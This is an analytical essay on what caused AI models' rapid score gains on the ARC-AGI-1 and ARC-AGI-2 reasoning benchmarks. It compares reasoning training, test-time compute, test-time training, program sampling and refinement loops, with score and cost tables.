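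OpenAI has described its models in simpler terms. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) says that reinforcement learning teaches o1 to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one isn't working. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese called the o-series models "just" language models with reinforcement learning added. He attributed o3's lead over o1 to more of that training. Neither account mentions a separate program that searches through chains of thought.

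The most detailed evidence concerns programming contests. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o3 with a version of o1 that the company prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Engineers designed a selection procedure for the o1 version, which wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. Other software then grouped the programs that behaved alike, ranked the groups and chose what to submit. The o1 version scored 213 points out of 600. An o3 model later scored 396 on the same problems without that procedure, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

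OpenAI found that during training o3 had developed its own ways of checking its work. For instance, it would write a slow but simple program and compare the output with that of a faster one. The researchers still drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, so some selection took place outside the model. These results are about coding, where a model can run its programs and see what they do. They make it plausible, but don't establish, that o3 solved ARC puzzles by similar trial and correction.

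Outsiders had reached a similar view of o1 before o3 appeared. Nathan Lambert, who had first thought that o1 ran a search at test time, argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) that large-scale reinforcement learning could account for everything OpenAI had shown. Many people took OpenAI's graph of accuracy rising with test-time compute as a sign of search, but Lambert pointed out that one could draw the same graph by sampling many ordinary answers and sorting them by length. *o1 a technical primer* likewise describes o1 as learning to search within its chain of thought, without an explicit search algorithm. Both accounts were informed guesses, since OpenAI had not disclosed the details.

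All of this fits a weaker version of Chollet's conjecture, in which the model proposes a rule in its own text, tests it against the examples, drops it and tries another. The stronger version, with a separate judge and a branching tree, has no direct support.

The difference affects how much the first form can claim. Chollet wrote in 2024 that o3's improvement proved that "architecture is everything." If McAleese's description is right, o3 was still the same broad kind of model and differed mostly in its training and the amount of reasoning it did. When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that reinforcement learning followed the same pattern as earlier scaling, with more computation giving better performance. It had increased both training computation and reasoning at test time by a further factor of ten, and scores were still rising. A defender of the general-factor view can reasonably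 call this another way to get general ability from more computation.

The gains also went well beyond coloured-grid puzzles. On a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI found that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, scores rose only from 88% to 91%. Those scores could not have risen much further, but the contrast still fits the first form, because the new training helped most on problems that a solver has to work out. The mathematics gain is harder to reconcile with Chollet's claim to Patel that the tests then in use, including those meant to measure reasoning, rewarded only memorisation. If that were so, gaining the ability to recombine should not have raised a model's score on a mathematics exam so much. Either such exams require recombination too, or the new training improved something broader.

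### The second form: reasoning bound to knowledge and checking

Chollet praised o3 but noted that it failed some very easy tasks, which suggested to him that it still differed from people in some basic way. A year later ARC Prize (2025), in its analysis of the year's results, tried to say what the difference was. It argued that AI systems could reliably automate a task if the model already had enough knowledge of the domain and the task gave a clear signal of whether an answer was right. Mathematics, coding and ARC puzzles meet both conditions, but choosing a worthwhile research question doesn't meet the second.

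The first condition concerns how densely a model's training data covers the kind of task it faces. The second follows from the use of reinforcement learning, which has little to reward when answers are hard to check. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models have loosened the old limitation but not removed it, because they still depend on having practised similar chains of reasoning, much as earlier models depended on having seen similar problems.

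ARC Prize finds this dependence strange because it thinks human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a domain. It therefore names a way to separate reasoning from knowledge among the new ideas that AI still needs. With this missing ingredient, a system could reason well about a subject it had never practised.

As stated, the claim draws too sharp a contrast between people and machines. Chollet himself told Patel that effective reasoning needs memory and that people always mix the two. A good lawyer can't diagnose a rare disease by reasoning alone. But people can often solve an ARC puzzle without practice, so it would be fairer to claim that they need much less coverage than machines do, which is a measurable difference of degree.

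ARC Prize supported its account with AI's successes that year on ARC-AGI-2, in the International Mathematical Olympiad and in a university programming contest. All three domains meet both conditions, so the successes show that AI does well where the conditions hold, but not whether it does badly elsewhere. Testing that requires tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly and with certainty.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was an early example. In OpenAI's own tests, people much preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some language tasks. The next generation did better outside the checkable domains. OpenAI reported that outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, with particular strength in programming, consulting and coming up with ideas. These are a company's claims about its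 own products, but they suggest that some of what models learn from checkable problems carries over to other problems.

More recent evidence points to a large remaining gap. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. To study whether AI can automate AI research, they asked leading agents to carry out open-ended research projects. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

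The evaluation nonprofit METR found something similar when it asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, some abilities kept improving exponentially.

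These findings are good evidence that a gap exists, though it is less certain that the gap is growing. Progress on verifiable tasks has been fast, but showing growth also requires repeated measurements on open-ended tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues described theirs as first results. Verdicts such as "rejected" or "not useful" can also hide improvement, because papers might get much better and still fall below a reviewer's standard. Near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-1 could have hidden improvement in the same way before 2024.

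The findings also don't show why the gap exists. ARC Prize would say that reasoning still depends on knowledge and checking. A defender of the general-factor view could say that designing a useful evaluation is harder than writing code, and that more capable models will manage it. A third possibility is the "contingent" world that Epoch AI described, in which each skill improves when developers work on it. Developers have worked most on the skills they can check. ARC Prize comes close to this view when it says that automation now depends on how much talent, computation and data society is willing to invest. If enough investment would close the gap in any domain, the missing ingredient is partly investment.

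### What would count against a missing ingredient?

A missing-ingredient theory can explain any ARC result if its proponents identify the ingredient only after a score has risen. They can say that a model that fails lacks the ingredient, that one that passes has acquired it, and that one that passes after training on many similar puzzles has merely memorised them. Each explanation may be correct in a particular case, but scores can test the theory only if somebody measures recombination or coverage separately.

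The problem is practical because developers rarely publish their training data. By late 2025, ARC Prize believed that reasoning models' scores reflected both some fluid intelligence and training on ARC-like data, but it acknowledged that it didn't know how much the training helped.

Chollet's defenders can best reply that he described the missing ingredient, at least in outline, before any o-series model was public. In June 2024 he told Patel that language models lacked a way to adapt while working on a task. He cited the best ARC solver of the time, a small model by Jack Cole that continued to train on each puzzle as it solved it. Chollet said such a model scored 1 or 2% without that step; Cole's model had reached about 35% with it and some further tricks. Chollet's theory also implied that ordinary base models would stay poor at ARC however large they grew, a prediction that could easily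 have proved false but has held so far.

The reply works less well for the details. Chollet had expected a search through executable programs, with a neural network in a supporting role. He noted in ARC Prize's analysis that o3 wrote its steps in ordinary language and couldn't test them by running them. He also thought that such models depended on chains of thought written by human experts, but Lambert's post in Interconnects quotes an OpenAI statement that models did even better when reinforcement learning refined their own chains. Chollet was right that models needed to adapt at test time but mistaken about how developers would get them to do it.

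The first form would be hard to defend if a base model solved most of ARC-AGI-1 without dense training on similar puzzles, or if reasoning models lost their whole advantage on puzzles in an unfamiliar format, since a real ability to recombine shouldn't depend on coloured grids.

It is harder to say what would refute the second form. ARC Prize wants its tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls "definitionally a moving target." When models close the gap on one test, ARC Prize designs another on which they fail. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it means a new low score can't by itself confirm that a particular mechanism is missing. Chollet has said he will accept that AI has reached general intelligence when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That could happen, but someone who hasn't found such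 a task can always keep looking.

Forecasts made before the scores came in are more useful. In December 2024 Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a large compute budget. Models did score very low when the test came out, but he had relied on early trials and so already had some evidence of the result. A year later, when the best verified score was 54%, ARC Prize judged that reaching the competition's target of 85% accuracy was now mainly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap still needed new ideas. By its account, high accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 depended mainly on making better use of existing methods.

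In the same analysis it predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would require new ideas. Now that a model has scored 99.9% in one test setup, defenders of the second form have to identify the new idea or explain why that score doesn't count.

The table compares what each position predicts. Under both the general-factor view and the second form, models should do badly on a new test at first and better later, so we can't tell the two apart by how long scores take to rise. It matters more whether scores rise before developers have trained models on anything similar.

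| | General-factor view | First form: reasoning models supplied the ingredient | Second form: something is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Improve on ARC as they improve elsewhere | Stay low without dense training on similar puzzles | Stay low without dense training on similar puzzles |
| Added test-time compute | Helps on ARC about as much as on other hard tests | Helps reasoning models a lot and base models little | Helps where the model knows the domain and can check answers |
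| Unseen formats | Scores follow general ability | Reasoning models keep most of their advantage | Scores drop sharply until training includes the format |
| Each new test | Scores rise with general ability, without targeted training | Existing reasoning methods succeed as they scale up | Scores stay low until developers add coverage or find a new idea |

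## What caused the 2024 jump on ARC-AGI-1

GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the preview version of o3 scored 76%. Between the two, OpenAI had built a generally better model, let it use far more computation on each puzzle, and trained it on some of the public tasks. The o3 result alone doesn't show how much each change contributed. Other experiments changed fewer things at once, so they can at least partly separate the causes.

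### Base models and the first reasoning models

Scaling up base models raised the score only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. ARC Prize puts GPT-4 near zero, and Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 4.5% on the semi-private set. Chollet and colleagues list 9% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini 1.5 on the public tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score of the base models they list, at 14%.

Later base models did no better. In June 2025 ARC Prize published a comparison, *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, that included a few models without reasoning. xAI's Grok 3 solved 5.5% of the tasks and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 4.4%, about the same as GPT-4o a year earlier. These are the most recent figures for well-known base models, since *ARC-AGI-3* gives no number for those of March 2026. In the same comparison, Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model that reasons before answering,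 scored 16.5% on its lowest reasoning setting, three times Grok 3's score at nearly the same cost of about one cent per task.

But the first models trained to reason at length were only about as good at these puzzles as the best model without that training. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model that ARC Prize tested, scored 18% on the semi-private set and 21% on the public set, the same public score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1, the first reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 15.8%. Some further change between o1-preview and o3 must therefore have contributed to the jump.

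### What the o3-preview test measured

ARC Prize tested the preview version of o3 with 6 attempts per task and with 1,024, two settings that OpenAI specified. The system probably chose its final answers by vote, since ARC Prize cites this test as an example of sampling with a consensus rule.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $27 |
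| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million | $1,900 |

On the semi-private tasks, the smaller run used 33.5 million tokens in total and took 1.3 minutes per task, while the larger run used 5.7 billion tokens and took 13.8 minutes per task.

The token counts were measured, but ARC Prize had to estimate the costs because OpenAI never released this version of the model. It has revised those estimates twice. In March 2025 it applied the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive reasoning model at the time, at roughly $600 per million tokens, which put the six-attempt run at about $200 per task. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, and the estimate for the same run fell to $27. ARC Prize seems to have missed one entry in the second revision. It still lists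 the six-attempt run on the public tasks at $167 per task, which matches the o1-pro price, so the table above recalculates it. At the o1-pro price, the 1,024-attempt run would have cost about $34,000 per task, and the six-attempt run would have exceeded the $10,000 limit for the public leaderboard. For comparison, ARC Prize paid people about $5 per task.

The larger semi-private run used about 172 times as much computation and gained 11.8 points. That is between seven and eight doublings of computation, which added about 1.6 points each on average. The share of tasks failed fell by nearly half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. At the current price, each additional task solved cost about $38,000. If the pattern continued, halving the errors again would take another 172-fold increase in computation and bring the cost to nearly $800,000 per task attempted. These figures are rough because, with 100 tasks,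 each score has a standard error of three or four points. Errors on the public tasks also fell by about half, from 17.2% to 8.5%, with about 86 times as many tokens.

The six-attempt run scored 71 points above GPT-4o, and going from six attempts to 1,024 added only 12 more, so mass sampling explains a small part of the jump. Most of it must have come from the reasoning the model wrote within each attempt, about 56,000 tokens, or from the training that made such long reasoning useful.

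### The model that OpenAI released

That training included ARC puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 of the 400 easy tasks, and gave no further details. This was within the rules, since those tasks are meant for training. But ARC Prize hadn't tested a version trained without them, so it couldn't tell how much they had contributed to the score.

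In April 2025 OpenAI released a model that it also called o3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it was a different model from the preview, with image input, less computation at test time, and tuning for chat and other products. OpenAI also said that it had not trained this model directly on ARC-AGI, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the tasks are public.

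The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, it failed to return answers to 7 of the 100 tasks, which ARC Prize marked wrong. At the high setting, it returned only 37 answers, of which 82% were correct. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier tasks. By June, ARC Prize had a usable result for the high setting, 60.8% at $0.50 per task. The more expensive o3-pro scored 59.3% at $4.16 per task.

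The best released version thus scored about 15 points below the cheaper preview run. Nobody knows which of the differences caused the drop. If the missing ARC training caused all of it, that training would account for about a fifth of the 71-point jump, and a model without it would still have scored 56 points more than GPT-4o. This isn't a strict upper limit, because other improvements in the released model could have hidden a larger effect, and OpenAI's statement doesn't rule out training on puzzles that resemble ARC. Still, direct training on the public tasks probably doesn't explain most of the jump.

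The reasoning settings are useful for another reason. They change how long a model reasons, while its training stays the same.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (released) | 41% | 53% | 61% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 42% | 59% |

The smaller o4-mini nearly tripled its score. This is some of the clearest evidence that more computation at test time raises ARC-AGI-1 scores, although the high-setting results come from a later round of testing. The extra computation didn't always help. On tasks that o3 solved at both medium and high, it used more tokens at high to reach the same answer, and both models' longest runs were more often wrong, presumably because the hardest tasks take longest.

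ARC Prize noted in April 2025 that most models producing a single chain of reasoning scored no higher than around 30%, and speculated that o3 might use some enhanced method. Models from other companies soon passed 30%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 40% by June. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, scored 80.0% with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, not much more than o3-preview had used on one of its attempts. Anthropic says in the system card that it trained Opus 4.5 on the public ARC-AGI-1 data, so this isn't a clean comparison either. By July 2026, scores had nearly reached the maximum. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% for that model.

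### Writing thousands of programs

Six months before o3, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to far higher without changing the model. As Greenblatt (2024) describes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he had GPT-4o write Python programs for each puzzle's rule and checked them against the solved examples.

For each task, GPT-4o received the grids as images and in several text formats, along with worked examples of careful reasoning. It then wrote about 5,000 programs. Software ran them on the task's examples and picked the 12 most promising. GPT-4o received the output of each of these and tried to correct the program, writing about 3,000 more in total. The answer for the test grid was the most common output among the programs that got every example right.

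This solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks with three answers allowed, or 48% with two. In ARC Prize's own test it scored 43% on the semi-private set. Greenblatt could also measure what each part contributed:

- Doubling the number of programs added about 3 points.
- Better prompts and clearer text versions of the grids raised the score from 25% to 30% at 1,024 programs per task.
- The correction step raised the final score from 37% to 50%. Without it, Greenblatt estimated, the best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per task to do as well, about 12 times as many as the whole method used.

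Feedback evidently helped much more than repetition. In a note on o1, ARC Prize compared OpenAI's graph of accuracy against computation with Greenblatt's results, and argued that accuracy will keep rising with the logarithm of computation as long as an outside check can recognise a correct answer. ARC puzzles provide such a check, because a program can be tested on whether it reproduces the examples. But the rise is slow, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million programs per task.

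Greenblatt used the result to argue against Chollet's claim that language models don't learn while they work. He argued that three statements can't all be true: scoring around 50% on ARC-AGI takes at least a little learning on each problem, picking the best of some 6,000 programs isn't itself learning, and language models never learn from their prompts. He rejected the third. Selecting from 6,000 random Python programs would fail, so GPT-4o must already have been writing programs close to the right one after seeing the examples.

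This is a good argument against the strong claim that base models can't recombine what they know, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. GPT-4o wrote a correct program so rarely that it needed thousands of tries, and it relied on a Python interpreter to identify the right one. Greenblatt also spent six days designing the procedure, so some of the adaptation to ARC was his. Program search can also do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without a language model. Chollet and colleagues report that a brute-force search reached 40% on the private set, and they concluded that language models hadn't yet given program search a decisive advantage at comparable budgets.

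Greenblatt expected that ARC-AGI would get "solved by scale," with suitable tools and prompting. He thought much of GPT-4o's trouble came from poor vision and coding rather than poor reasoning. It couldn't reliably read the colours in images of grids larger than 12 by 12, and it constantly made small coding errors. Better vision and coding would have raised its score with the same method, as the general-factor view would predict.

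Jeremy Berman took the method further with a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (Berman, 2024) describes his version as evolutionary. The model writes a first generation of programs, software ranks them by how many examples they get right and then by how many individual squares, and the best ones go into new prompts that ask for improved versions. Some prompts combine several programs that solve different examples, so that a partial solution to an unusual example isn't lost. His version scored 53.6% on the semi-private set with up to 500 programs per task.

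Berman also tested whether successive generations helped. On 60 of the easier training tasks, he compared one generation of 200 programs with four generations of 50 each. The single generation solved 42 tasks and the four generations solved 45. A difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance, though 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later generations.

The leaderboard's rules capped Berman's costs at $10,000 for 500 tasks, or $20 per task. By the current estimate, o3-preview's six attempts at each task cost $27 in total, and it scored 22 points higher without a Python interpreter. So o3 did internally, with better results, something that had required an elaborate procedure outside the model a few months earlier.

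### Training on the puzzle in front of the model

Teams in the offline competition couldn't use GPT-4o or Claude. Many took a small open model and trained it further on each puzzle as it came up, a method called test-time training. A puzzle has only about three solved examples, so the system has to make its own exercises from them. It hides the output of one example and practises predicting it from the others. With the invented task about the largest shape, it would study examples 1 and 2 and predict the output of example 3, then study 1 and 3 and predict 2. Rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids turns a few exercises into hundreds. After a short round of training, the model answers the real test grid. It then goes back to its original weights for the next puzzle.

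Test-time training allows something close to a controlled experiment on the missing ingredient, because a model with the same knowledge and earlier training can attempt the same puzzles with and without adapting to them first. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with versions of Meta's Llama 3. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) made it with LongT5, an older Google model, on the private competition tasks. Jack Cole had pioneered the technique on ARC in 2023.

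| Study | Model | Tasks | Without test-time training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 80 public | 5% | 29% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 400 public | 18% | 47% |
| Cole and Osman | LongT5 base, full puzzle training | 100 private | 13% | 39% |
| Cole and Osman | LongT5 large, about 10% of puzzle training | 100 private | 18% | 26% |
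| Cole and Osman | LongT5 small, about 10% of puzzle training | 100 private | 5% | 12% |

Adaptation raised the score in every row. Some of the larger Llama model's gain came from voting, which Akyürek and colleagues added at the same time. The model answers several rotated and mirrored versions of the puzzle, software reverses those changes in the answers, and the most common answer is submitted. Cole and Osman's fully trained model scored 5% when it answered directly, 13% with voting, and 39% with voting and test-time training. Test-time training added more than voting did, though they don't report a score for test-time training alone.

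Akyürek and colleagues found that larger models did better before adapting, but that their 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models scored the same afterwards. How the model practised mattered a good deal. Leaving out the rotated and recoloured versions cut the number of tasks solved by 55%. Training on bare pairs of grids, instead of small puzzles with a hidden answer, cut it by 38%, which suggests that the model benefited from practice at inferring a rule from examples, and not just from seeing more grids.

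Both groups, however, had first trained their language models on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues' small model solved none of the 80 tasks before this training, 5% after it, and 29% after adaptation. Cole and Osman found that test-time training helped more when the model had practiced more beforehand. It added 8 points to the score of their large model, which had seen about a tenth of the practice puzzles, and 26 points to that of the fully trained base model, although the base model had started from a lower score. They call extensive earlier practice "indispensable" and think it teaches a model things people take for granted, such as preferring simple rules and checking a rule against every example. Earlier training and adaptation therefore worked together, which makes it hard to name one of them as the missing ingredient.

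Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) later varied both on purpose in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*. They trained two tiny specialised networks, each with 20 combinations of earlier practice and test-time training. Raising the amount of test-time training about twentyfold improved the score in every comparison, typically by 5 or 6 points. Earlier practice had a less consistent effect. Without it, one network solved up to 35.5% of the public evaluation tasks after training only on each task's own examples, and earlier practice raised its best score to 40%. The other network's best score rose from 19.6% to 37.5%. Each result comes from a single run, and every combination included some test-time training, so the study measures the effect of increasing that training but not how the networks would do without it.

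In the 2024 competition, the winning team, the ARChitects, used test-time training to score 53.5% on the private set. Cole and Osman's team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but couldn't win because it didn't publish its code. Chollet and colleagues found no model that scored above 11% by answering directly, without adapting. That ceiling may be a little low, since Cole and Osman's large model scored 18% with voting alone, but even 18% is far below the winning score.

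These entries used about ten cents of computing per task. Entries on the public leaderboard could use roughly 1,000 times as much, and the best of them, Berman's, did no better. The comparison is loose because the test sets differ, but it suggests that method mattered more than budget in 2024. According to ARC Prize, by the time of the o3 test a large ensemble of the cheap competition entries could score 81% on the private set, more than o3-preview scored on the semi-private set with six attempts.

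Some published scores dropped more than others on hidden tasks. Akyürek and colleagues combined their method with a model that writes programs and solved about 62% of the public evaluation tasks, which matches the average person, but only 47.5% of the hidden, semi-private ones. ARC Prize treats a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting. The researchers suggested that the hidden tasks differed more from their training data, which implies that training coverage helped. The gap for o3-preview was 7 points.

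### How far each view explains the jump

The general-factor view explains well why the jump was sudden, given ARC-AGI-1's steep curve. It also fits the fact that the released o3 did well without direct training on the test. The spread of scores among reasoning models in June 2025, from 16% for R1 through 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 61% for o3, fits the view too. If each model had either had or lacked a single mechanism, one would expect the scores to form two clusters.

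The general-factor view has more trouble explaining why the base models stayed near 5% while they improved at other things. It also has trouble explaining why LongT5, which is far weaker than GPT-4o on any general measure, solved 39% of the private tasks after adapting to each puzzle, while GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private ones. A defender can answer that specialists often beat generalists at their speciality, and that the factor describes general-purpose models. That is fair, but it implies that one can raise an ARC-AGI-1 score a long way without raising general ability. The view also has trouble with o4-mini, whose score went from 21% to 59% with a change of setting. A single number for a model's ability can't describe that unless each setting counts as a separate model.

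Akyürek and colleagues also tried test-time training on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult language and reasoning tests. It raised the average score from 50.5% to 57.8%, a much smaller gain than on ARC. On one test, which asks for the value of a logical expression, the score fell from 86% to 80%. The comparison with ARC isn't quite fair, because language questions can't be rotated or recoloured to make extra exercises and the model had no earlier practice on similar tests. Still, the results suggest that adaptation doesn't help equally on all hard tests, and that ARC rewards it unusually well, as Chollet intended.

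The evidence therefore favours a version of the missing-ingredient view in which the ingredient is adaptation to the particular puzzle. GPT-4o adapted through a Python interpreter and thousands of guesses, LongT5 through extra training on each puzzle, and o3 through long reasoning. This explanation holds whether or not Chollet is right in his conjecture that o3 runs a guided search.

Nobody can say how much of o3's gain came from reasoning training and how much from test-time compute. That would require comparing a base model with a reasoning model built from it, each under a low and a high limit on thinking tokens. The base model with the high limit is the difficult case. Greenblatt's experiment comes closest, but it gave GPT-4o an interpreter, hand-written examples and a selection rule that o3 didn't have. A base model that wrote 56,000 tokens about a puzzle without these aids would probably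 waste most of them, since it hasn't been trained to notice a mistake and start again. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use those tokens, but the training has little effect on a puzzle if the model has no room to write. OpenAI could run a version of this comparison, and could also test o3-preview without ARC tasks in its training data, as ARC Prize wanted in 2024, but it has published neither result.

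## How ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from near zero to saturation

The released version of o3 solved 53% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at its medium setting. In May 2025 it solved 3% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks at the same setting. Eighteen months later the best model solved 95.8% of them, according to *Results*, ARC Prize's running table of scores.

### What made the tasks harder

Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, long before reasoning models appeared. Its tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and more ideas to combine than ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Reviewers also compared the tasks with one another to make sure no single program was likely to solve two of them.

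In one task, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each one into the hole that matches its shape. In another, the solver places objects one after another, and each object's position depends on where the last one ended up. In a third, the solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, and the colour of a shape's outline determines whether it goes left or right.

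Another type of task uses symbols. Here is a small invented example, with the input on the left and the output on the right.

```
2 2 2 0 3 3 3 3 3        2 2 2 0 3 3 3 3 3
2 0 2 0 3 0 3 0 3        2 0 2 0 3 0 3 0 3
2 2 2 0 3 3 3 3 3        2 2 2 0 3 3 3 3 3
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
5 5 5 5 0 0 5 5 5        2 2 2 2 0 0 3 3 3
5 0 0 5 0 0 5 0 5        2 0 0 2 0 0 3 0 3
5 5 5 5 0 0 5 5 5        2 2 2 2 0 0 3 3 3
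0 0 0 0 0 0 5 0 5        0 0 0 0 0 0 3 0 3
0 0 0 0 0 0 5 5 5        0 0 0 0 0 0 3 3 3
```

The two rectangles at the top are a key. One hole means colour 2 and two holes mean colour 3, and the solver recolours the lower shapes to match. The next example would have a different key, so remembering that one hole means 2 would not help. No single step is difficult, but the solver has to notice that the rectangles are a key, count holes, look up the colours and redraw everything without an error. A solver that counted empty squares instead of holes would find two in the lower left shape and wrongly give it colour 3.

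### The low scores of 2025

In mid-May 2025, o3 and the smaller o3-mini shared the top score of 3.0%, or three to four tasks in a set of 120. The expensive o1-pro scored 0.9% at its low setting, below the 1.6% scored by the brute-force search program that won the first contest in 2020. Chollet and colleagues treated anything below 5% as noise, so these results couldn't be used to rank the models.

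Many people took the scores as evidence that a gap between humans and models remained. At least two members of the public had solved each task, and reasoning models had just learned to handle the format. Chollet and colleagues thought that a model might recognise the stacking in a task like the one above but fail to use the outline's colour to choose the side. On this reading, o3 had learned to find single rules but still couldn't combine several.

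This interpretation lasted into 2026. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found that program search, neural networks and mixtures of the two all scored only a third to a half as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1. It concluded that all these methods were fundamentally limited in combining known rules in new ways. But its figures included an exception, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored over 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a drop of only about an eighth.

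### Two percent to 96% in eighteen months

The table shows scores on the semi-private tasks, with ARC Prize's cost per task where known. The dates show when each score was reported.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o4-mini, medium | 2.4% | |
| May 2025 | o3, medium | 3.0% | |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
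| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop | 54% | about $30 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | |

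Most of the rise took place in the five months from December 2025. By November 2026, the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored between 91% and 96%, a range of about five tasks, so the test no longer separates them well. These scores are far above the average human tester's 60% and a little below the panel's 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that even solvers that run offline have passed 85%.

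Cheaper models trailed the best ones by some months. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 61.3% in October 2026, which would have been a record at the end of 2025. Some other models released that month scored far lower, including Beam 1.0 from the American company Reflection (23.5%) and one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models (1.9%).

### Refinement loops

In early December 2025, before GPT-5.2 came out, the startup Poetiq held the highest verified score. It had built software around Gemini 3 Pro without training its own model. The software runs a refinement loop, a method that ARC Prize (2025) describes as generating many candidate solutions, checking them, and using the results to improve the next ones. The loop repeats for each puzzle until a candidate reproduces every solved example.

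On the invented task, the model's first candidate might recolour each shape according to its number of empty squares. The check would show that the lower left shape had come out in colour 3 instead of 2. The model would get this result and its original rule, and might then try counting connected holes. Without the check, it might have submitted the first answer.

Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to about $30 per task. Spending doubled a little over five times, and each doubling added about 4.4 points on average. Repeating o3-preview's attempts had added only about 1.6 points per doubling on ARC-AGI-1. The comparison is rough because o3-preview was already near the top of its test, where further points are harder to gain, but the result is consistent with Greenblatt's finding that feedback helps more than repetition.

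Poetiq reported that the loop reached similar accuracy with another company's model, Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. But ARC Prize found that adding such loops from outside had become worthwhile only with the models of late 2025, and that the loops still depended on the underlying model's knowledge of the domain. That knowledge matters because a loop can only select and repair ideas the model can produce.

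### Writing and running code

A candidate solution can be a computer program or a set of instructions in English. A computer can run a program on the examples without mistakes and using very little compute, whereas a model has to carry out English instructions and may misapply a correct rule. On ARC-AGI-1, having GPT-4o write and run thousands of Python programs had raised its score from 5% to 43%.

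Designers of refinement loops have tried both Python and English. Eric Pang's 2025 system wrote Python and built up a library of useful pieces. Jeremy Berman, whose 2024 system had also written Python, switched to English in 2025, and ARC Prize honoured both entries. Vahdati and colleagues describe Poetiq's method as repeatedly transforming a program. Its 23-point gain doesn't show how much running code helped, because the loop also gave Gemini many more attempts and feedback on its errors.

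Later models did better without either aid. ARC Prize gives hosted models no way to run code on ARC-AGI-2, so GPT-5.5 scored 85% and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% by reading grids and writing out their answers as grids. Running code can make up for careless execution, but it can't have been the missing ingredient, since these models scored well without it.

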